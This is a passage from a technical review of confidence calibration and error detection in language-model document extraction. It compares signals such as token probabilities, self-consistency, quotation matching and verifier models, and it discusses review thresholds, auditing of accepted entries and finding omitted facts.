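Li and Zhu (2026), in *Evaluating ChatGPT on Medical Information Extraction Tasks*, found that GPT-3.5's stated confidence was nearly the same for right and wrong entries. GPT-3.5 was more than three years old when the paper appeared in January 2026, so this negative result is weak evidence about a current extractor. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, examined thousands of papers that evaluate language models and found that the median paper also tested models well behind the best available at the time.

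There seem to be no comparable tests on legal documents or systematic reviews, although people use language models for extraction in both. *From Data Room to Report* (2026) describes a system for checking a company's contracts before a takeover, which labels each answer as exact, inferred or not found. "Exact" means that the model copied the answer from the document, which a program could verify. The labels might work as a rough confidence scale, since an inference can go wrong in more ways than a copy. Testing this would require comparing the error rates of exact and inferred answers.

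### What separates the good results from the bad

The differences in calibration mostly reflect how many entries were right. Nearly all of Haiku's entries were right, compared with at most 32% of those in the threat-report audit, so equally high confidence would look well calibrated in the first study and poorly calibrated in the second. A low expected calibration error on easy documents is therefore no reason to trust a model's stated confidence on hard ones.

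For ranking, bunching of the confidence scores matters more. Most of GPT-5-nano's errors were among the quarter of its answers with the lowest confidence, while nearly all the scores in the threat-report audit were 80 or more. GLM's results show that some differences within the top band were still informative, but a reviewer has to check a sample to find them.

How well stated confidence predicts errors probably also depends on where the errors come from. Some come from vague or incomplete text, such as "mild to moderate" narrowing, or an injury description that mentions both a hand and a finger. The model can detect this ambiguity because it is in the text. Other errors come from a clear passage that the model applies to the wrong thing. The sentence on the stolen laptop is clear, so an extractor that wrongly takes the figure of 3,100 patients from it has no obvious reason to state low confidence.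 An invoice scan can have the same effect if a blurred 3 looks like a clear 8.

This explanation fits most of the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. The studies also used different models, prompts and documents, and any of these differences could be responsible. GLM's success on groups is a partial exception, since many of the errors there were background mentions. Its confidence may have followed how prominent a group was in the report, which would explain why counting mentions worked about as well. Invented values like the $2.4 million were too rare in the audit to show whether confidence falls when the text offers no support.

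A stronger model doesn't reliably give better confidence numbers. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, gave more useful numbers than many larger models. GPT-6.1-Sol was as overconfident as the cheap models on threat reports. In Sánchez's test on financial documents, two leading models differed widely in how informative their numbers were. One possible reason, based on research Cacioli cites, is that the internal signal that determines a model's stated confidence can be almost unrelated to the one that tracks whether its answer is right. A team that switches extractors therefore has to test the confidence numbers again, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

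## Other signals of error, and choosing what people should review

Stated confidence is only one clue that an entry may be wrong. Others come from the probabilities the extractor assigned to its words, repeated readings, the document and a second model. The table shows how each would probably work on the Larkfield record, where the extractor took the figure of 3,100 patients from an earlier breach and made up the $2.4 million figure.

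| Signal | How it works | 3,100 patients | $2.4 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | averages the probabilities the model gave to the word fragments in the entry | probably misses it | may catch it |
| Self-consistency | counts how many repeated runs return the same entry | misses it if every run picks the earlier breach | catches it if the runs invent different amounts |
| Two different readings | compares the answers to two differently designed prompts | catches it if one reading finds 48,200 | probably catches it |
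| Source search | looks for the value and its quotation in the document | misses it | catches it |
| Legibility | measures how clearly software could read that part of a scan | no use on clean text | no use on clean text |
| Verifier model | asks another model to check the entry | catches it unless the verifier misreads the same sentence | probably catches it |

Token probabilities cost nothing extra, but averaging them can hide one doubtful digit. If four tokens have a probability of 0.99 and the fifth has 0.55, the average is still about 0.9. The probabilities also fall when a correct answer can be worded in several good ways, as it can for "way in". Goh and Mueller couldn't get them for GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, and they weren't available for Anthropic's models.

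In Qian's audit, self-consistency was the only one of the three signals to reach the pass mark in every case, and it did slightly better than stated confidence on invoices. But it requires extra runs, and five runs produce only a few distinct scores, so many entries tie. It also gives a perfect score to any entry that the model misreads the same way every time.

Agreement between different models has the same weakness. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Systematic Literature Review of Disease Spread Models* (2026) suggests that when two models agree with each other more than with the human reference, the reference may be wrong. That is sometimes true, but models often make the same errors, so someone still has to check the document.

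Disagreement can also be too common to narrow down what people should review. *QuanReview* (Musacchio, Giner Pulero and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model annotations of quantities in 4,457 humanitarian records. Its software could merge only 8% of the documents without a person and left 3,131 possible conflicts for reviewers.

### Finding the evidence in the document

The check that takes the least computation is a program that searches the document for the extracted value. It finds no match for $2.4 million, which isn't in the Larkfield report, but it also misses the correct date, 2026-03-02, because the report writes it as "2 March 2026". *VERDICT* (Harikrishnan, Vignesh and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with business documents. The search found no match for 7.5% of fields overall, and for 688 of the 1,263 fields in one currency column, because the extractor had standardized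 the format of the values.

Quotations are easier to search for, although models don't copy them perfectly. Barrow, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *SafePassage*, had nine models extract dates, judges and other details from Canadian refugee decisions. Even with the best models, 5% to 10% of the quotations did not match the document exactly, and with Llama 4 Scout the figure was 42%. The models had corrected scanning errors and misspellings, dropped words or translated them. SafePassage therefore allows for small differences:

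1. The extractor returns each entry with a short quotation copied from the document.
2. A program finds the passage most similar to the quotation, character by character, and rejects the entry if fewer than 60% of the characters match.
3. A second model reads that passage and decides whether it supports the entry.

Suppose the extractor supported its figure of $2.4 million with the invented quotation "expects the incident to cost $2.4 million". The quotation would pass the second step, because 39 of its 41 characters match the report. But the model in the third step reads the report's own words, which give $1.9 million, so it should reject the entry.

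SafePassage caught 78% of the unsupported entries when GPT-4.1 did the final check, and 88% of the entries it flagged were unsupported. Barrow and colleagues then trained a much smaller model on GPT-4.1's verdicts, followed by 500 human labels. With that model doing the check, SafePassage caught 86% of the unsupported entries, and 93% of its flags were correct. The labels took two hours to collect, and each check costs about a two-thousandth as much as with GPT-4.1. But the small model was trained only on this schema, so a new schema would need new labels.

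The short quotations are a weakness, because the extraction prompt asks for only the value and one or two neighbouring words. The Larkfield report contains "records of 3,100 patients", which seems to support the entry, so the 3,100 would pass. A quotation long enough to include "in an earlier breach, in 2023" would give the second model a chance to reject it.

VERDICT gives separate confidence scores for an extracted value and its location on the page, because one can be right when the other is wrong. A small vision model receives the page and the values another model extracted, and draws a box around the source of each value. A classifier then computes both scores from the vision model's internal activations, its output probabilities, and a comparison of the value with the text in the box.

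On documents like those in its training data, VERDICT's AUROC was 0.940 for values and 0.867 for locations. On two unfamiliar kinds of form, AUROC fell to 0.611 and 0.783 for values and to 0.636 and 0.739 for locations. Confidence in a value was also less informative when the schema had another field of the same type, which would affect the three dates in the Larkfield schema.

Harikrishnan and colleagues then labelled about 120 fields from each new kind of form and continued the classifier's training. For locations, AUROC rose from 0.641 to 0.905 on one form and from 0.675 to 0.829 on the other. For values, it rose from 0.605 to 0.799 on the first form but fell from 0.841 to 0.745 on the second, and was still only 0.769 with 358 labels. The second form may have had too few errors to learn from, since about 86% of its values were right. A team that retrains a classifier should keep some labels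 aside to check that the new version works better than the old one.

### ExtractConf: two readings and 40 features

Kumar's ExtractConf, the classifier from the invoice comparison, combines most of these signals. It works in five steps:

1. A call to GPT-4o goes through the schema and asks for the value of each field. Because the prompt expects an answer, the model tends to invent one when the field is missing from the page.
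2. Another call starts from the document and asks the model to list the values that stand out. This reading invents less but overlooks values in inconspicuous places.
3. Both calls return the words near each value. A program looks for these words in the output of optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns a scan into text, and so finds the part of the page that each call used.
4. The program computes 40 features of the entry.
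5. A classifier trained on labelled entries turns the features into one score.

The two prompts tend to produce different mistakes, whereas running the same prompt again would tend to repeat its typical ones. If the first call returns a value for a field and the second finds nothing, the model may have invented the value.

Kumar trained the classifier on 1,072 fields from invoices and tested it on another 267. The table shows how well it did with one group of features at a time. Every version also used five features for the type of field, such as date or free text.

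| Features | Number | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities in both calls | 14 | 0.880 |
| OCR: how clearly the software read the value and its label, and whether the value is on the page | 12 | 0.896 |
| Agreement between the two values | 2 | 0.828 |
| Position: distance between the two regions, and the sharpness of the image there | 7 | 0.814 |
| All 40 features | 40 | 0.928 |

Legibility is useful because a model can misread a blurred 3 as an 8 and still give the 8 a high probability. But the difference between 0.896 and 0.880 is too small to mean much with 71 wrong fields in the test. The rise from 0.911 to 0.928 when Kumar added the second reading is also too small to mean much, though the paper presents it as the largest single gain.

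Training made a bigger difference, raising the AUROC on these fields from 0.705 for a plain average of the token probabilities to 0.880. Some of that gain probably comes from using the field type, since some types are harder than others.

In the top confidence band, 99.1% of fields were right, compared with 73.4% of all fields. On a test of this size, 99.1% must mean one error in about 111 fields, so the band can hold only about 42% of the fields. The true error rate in the band could be as high as 5%.

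Kumar's paper also reports an average error of 0.043 over all automation rates. When 26.6% of the fields are wrong and AUROC is 0.928, the lowest possible average is about 0.056, so at least one of the figures is mistaken.

When Kumar applied the classifier to 828 fields from shop receipts without retraining it, AUROC fell to 0.858, which is still good. But the scores matched the actual error rates poorly, as they had on invoices, with an expected calibration error of 0.237 on receipts and 0.199 on invoices. Recalibrating on labelled receipts reduced the calibration error on receipts to 0.025. Kumar suggests that about 165 labels would be enough, but the paper's five-fold method normally fits on four fifths of the data, or about 660 fields here.

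### CONSTRUCT: one call, five calls or a call per field

Unlike ExtractConf, CONSTRUCT (Goh and Mueller's method) needs no labelled training data. It sends the finished record and the original prompt to a verifier model in five parallel calls.

| Calls | What the verifier does | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | argues why the record might be wrong, then rates it | one for the record |
| 2 | rates every field, once from 0 to 100 and once with five labels from "certain" to "likely incorrect" | one per field from each call |
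| 2 | lists the doubtful fields, then rates the record | 0.1 for a listed field, 0.9 for any other, and one for the record |

A field's final score is the average of its four scores. To score the whole record, CONSTRUCT takes the harmonic mean of the field ratings from each of the two calls that rate every field, then averages those two means with the three direct ratings of the record.

A harmonic average works well when a single error can spoil a record. If nine fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.86, which hides the low score. The harmonic average is 10 / (9/0.95 + 1/0.05), or 0.34.

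The three kinds of prompt make up for each other's weaknesses. A verifier that rates only the whole record tends to overlook mistakes in some fields. One that rates every field in a single call covers them all but checks each less carefully. A separate call for each field avoids both problems, but a schema with 56 fields then needs 56 calls instead of 5. Goh and Mueller (2025) report in *Real-Time Error Detection for LLM Structured Outputs* that some customers with more than 50 fields hit their provider's usage limits this way.

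Goh and Mueller compared the methods on four datasets: financial news, personal data, insurance claims and tables. Five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced the records, and GPT-4.1-mini checked them all. CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for whole records on every dataset. It was also better than both judges at finding the wrong fields. The judge that used a separate call for each field was better at this than the one that scored all the fields in one call. Token probabilities worked well for some models and badly for others.

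The judges were a weak baseline, though, because their prompt came from a study of chatbots. Its criteria included helpfulness, depth and creativity, which have little to do with whether an extracted date is correct. CONSTRUCT's prompts instruct the verifier to be strict and to treat wrongly empty fields as errors. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of five calls from that of better instructions. Removing any one call lowered AUROC by 3% to 6%, so each adds something, but nobody tested a single call with equally good instructions.

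Goh and Mueller also suggest that teams could review only the 1% to 5% of cases with untrustworthy output and automate the rest, but their benchmark doesn't support this. Even on the easiest dataset, the best model made at least one error in 23% of the records, so reviewing 5% of the records would leave most of those with errors uncorrected.

Kumar's method comes from Perfios, and Goh and Mueller's comes from Cleanlab. Both companies sell such tools, so independent tests would be valuable. For a short schema like Larkfield's, one call per field is affordable and easy to build. For a schema with 50 fields, a team could make one call for the whole record and separate calls for the few fields where errors have serious consequences.

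### Letting the judge trigger a new extraction

An entry with a low score can also go back to the extractor. In *DTScribe*, a judge rates each of 21 descriptions of a digital twin from 1 to 5. The extractor then retries any description rated below 4 up to two times, with the judge's comments in the prompt.

The judge raised accuracy by only about 2% (for example, from 85% to about 87%). It also nearly tripled the run time, because the extraction step took ten times as long. *DTScribe* recommends leaving the judge out. However, its accuracy measure only checks whether the extractor correctly reported each characteristic as present or absent. The judge may have improved the descriptions, which this measure doesn't assess.

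### What a good ranking is worth

Suppose an extractor returns 1,000 entries, 100 of them are wrong, and reviewers have time to check 200. We'll assume they correct every error they see.

| | Random review | Review guided by a signal |
|---|---|---|
| Errors among the 200 reviewed | 20 | 70 |
| Errors among the 800 accepted | 80 | 30 |
| Error rate among the accepted | 10% | 3.75% |

Reviewing entries at random corrects 20 errors but leaves the accepted entries no more accurate than before. If a signal is used to choose the entries and 70 of the errors fall in the reviewed group, reviewers correct 50 more errors for the same amount of work.

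### Setting the threshold

Before choosing a threshold, people need to label a random sample of entries, ideally a few hundred. It helps to look at the results field by field. In *What Quality Engineers Need to Know About Generative AI* (2026), reviewers of two extraction projects found problems with how fields were defined. If a field such as "date of discovery" is ambiguous, rewriting its description will help more than adjusting the threshold.

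The sample then shows how often entries with a given score are wrong, so the team can recalibrate the scores. The team may have to recalibrate them separately for different kinds of field. ExtractConf's scores were well calibrated for numbers but too high for free text.

The threshold for review should depend on the cost of an error. If a check costs $2 and an uncorrected error costs $40, a check pays off when the chance of an error is above 2/40, or 5%. If reviewers catch only 80% of errors, the threshold rises to 6.25%. A wrong number of patients may do more harm than a vague description of the way in, so the two fields can have different thresholds.

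This rule applies to the next entries in line for review, not to the average of all accepted entries. In the example above, the 800 accepted entries have an error rate of 3.75%, but the 100 most doubtful might contain 10 errors. Reviewing those would cost $200 and save $400. If the next 100 contained 4 errors, reviewing them would cost $200 and save $160, so the team should stop after the first 100.

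Some teams need a firm limit on the error rate. *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026) and *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (2026) both use a method called Learn-Then-Test, which runs a hypothesis test on labelled data for each possible threshold. It allows a threshold only if the test rules out, at a chosen confidence level, an error rate above the limit.

Such guarantees take many labels. To show with 95% confidence that under 2% of accepted entries are wrong, people would have to check 149 randomly chosen ones and find no errors. A separate guarantee for each of ten fields would take 1,490 checks. Each guarantee holds only for documents like the labelled ones.

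In VERDICT, 94% of locations with a confidence of at least 0.80 were right on familiar documents, but only 78% and 68% were right on the two new kinds of form. A team that kept its old threshold would have accepted far more errors, and the scores would not have revealed the change.

### Checking accepted entries

People have to keep checking a random sample of the accepted entries to notice a problem like this, because reviewing only the low-scoring entries misses errors with high scores, such as a 3,100 that no signal flagged.

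The audit of each batch can be small if auditing continues over time. Finding 4 errors in 100 accepted entries gives an interval for the error rate of about 1% to 10%, which is too wide to show that the signal beats random review. Finding 15 errors in 400 entries, with 20 checked from each of 20 batches, narrows the interval to about 2% to 6%. If the error rate jumps, the team should label a new sample and reset the threshold.

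Reviewers can also miss errors, since people tend to accept a value already on the screen. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) avoids this by having people extract the data first. GPT-4 then checks their entries against the paper, and a person settles any disagreement. This takes too long to do for every document, but it suits the audit sample, where a reviewer could fill in the field before seeing the extractor's answer.

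A team also needs a new sample when it changes the extractor, judge or prompt. Harikrishnan and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with the less accurate Claude Haiku 4.5 as the extractor. The AUROC for values rose from 0.940 to 0.956, so it gave no sign that the error rate among values accepted at a threshold of 0.90 had risen from 5.5% to 9.6%.

### Searching for omissions

Like stated confidence, a ranking of entries can't reveal a fact the extractor left out. SafePassage, for example, can only remove entries. Suppose the 1,000 entries in the example came from 125 reports with eight entries and two nulls each, like the Larkfield record. The error rate among accepted entries would be 3.75% whether all 250 nulls were correct or all were omissions.

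Omissions are common enough to matter. In *Do LLM-derived text features improve electricity price forecasts beyond document activity?* (2026), people compared extractions from 20 news articles with the articles themselves and found omissions in 8. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro extracted a table of results from a cancer trial in one attempt. Of the 12 rows it should have returned, 8 had at least one error and 2 were missing. A reviewer who checked every returned row against the trial paper could have corrected those 8 and still not noticed the 2 missing rows.

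Reviewers therefore need to reserve some of their time for finding omissions. Part B of the Larkfield rubric is one way to search for them, and a person can check any passage it finds that is missing from the record. CONSTRUCT also scores nulls, and ExtractConf's document-guided reading could suggest values for them, although Kumar didn't test this.

A model can overlook the same fact in both the extraction and the search. To find out how often this happens, people should read a few randomly chosen documents in full and fill in the schema themselves. The share of their facts that the record also contains is a direct estimate of coverage.
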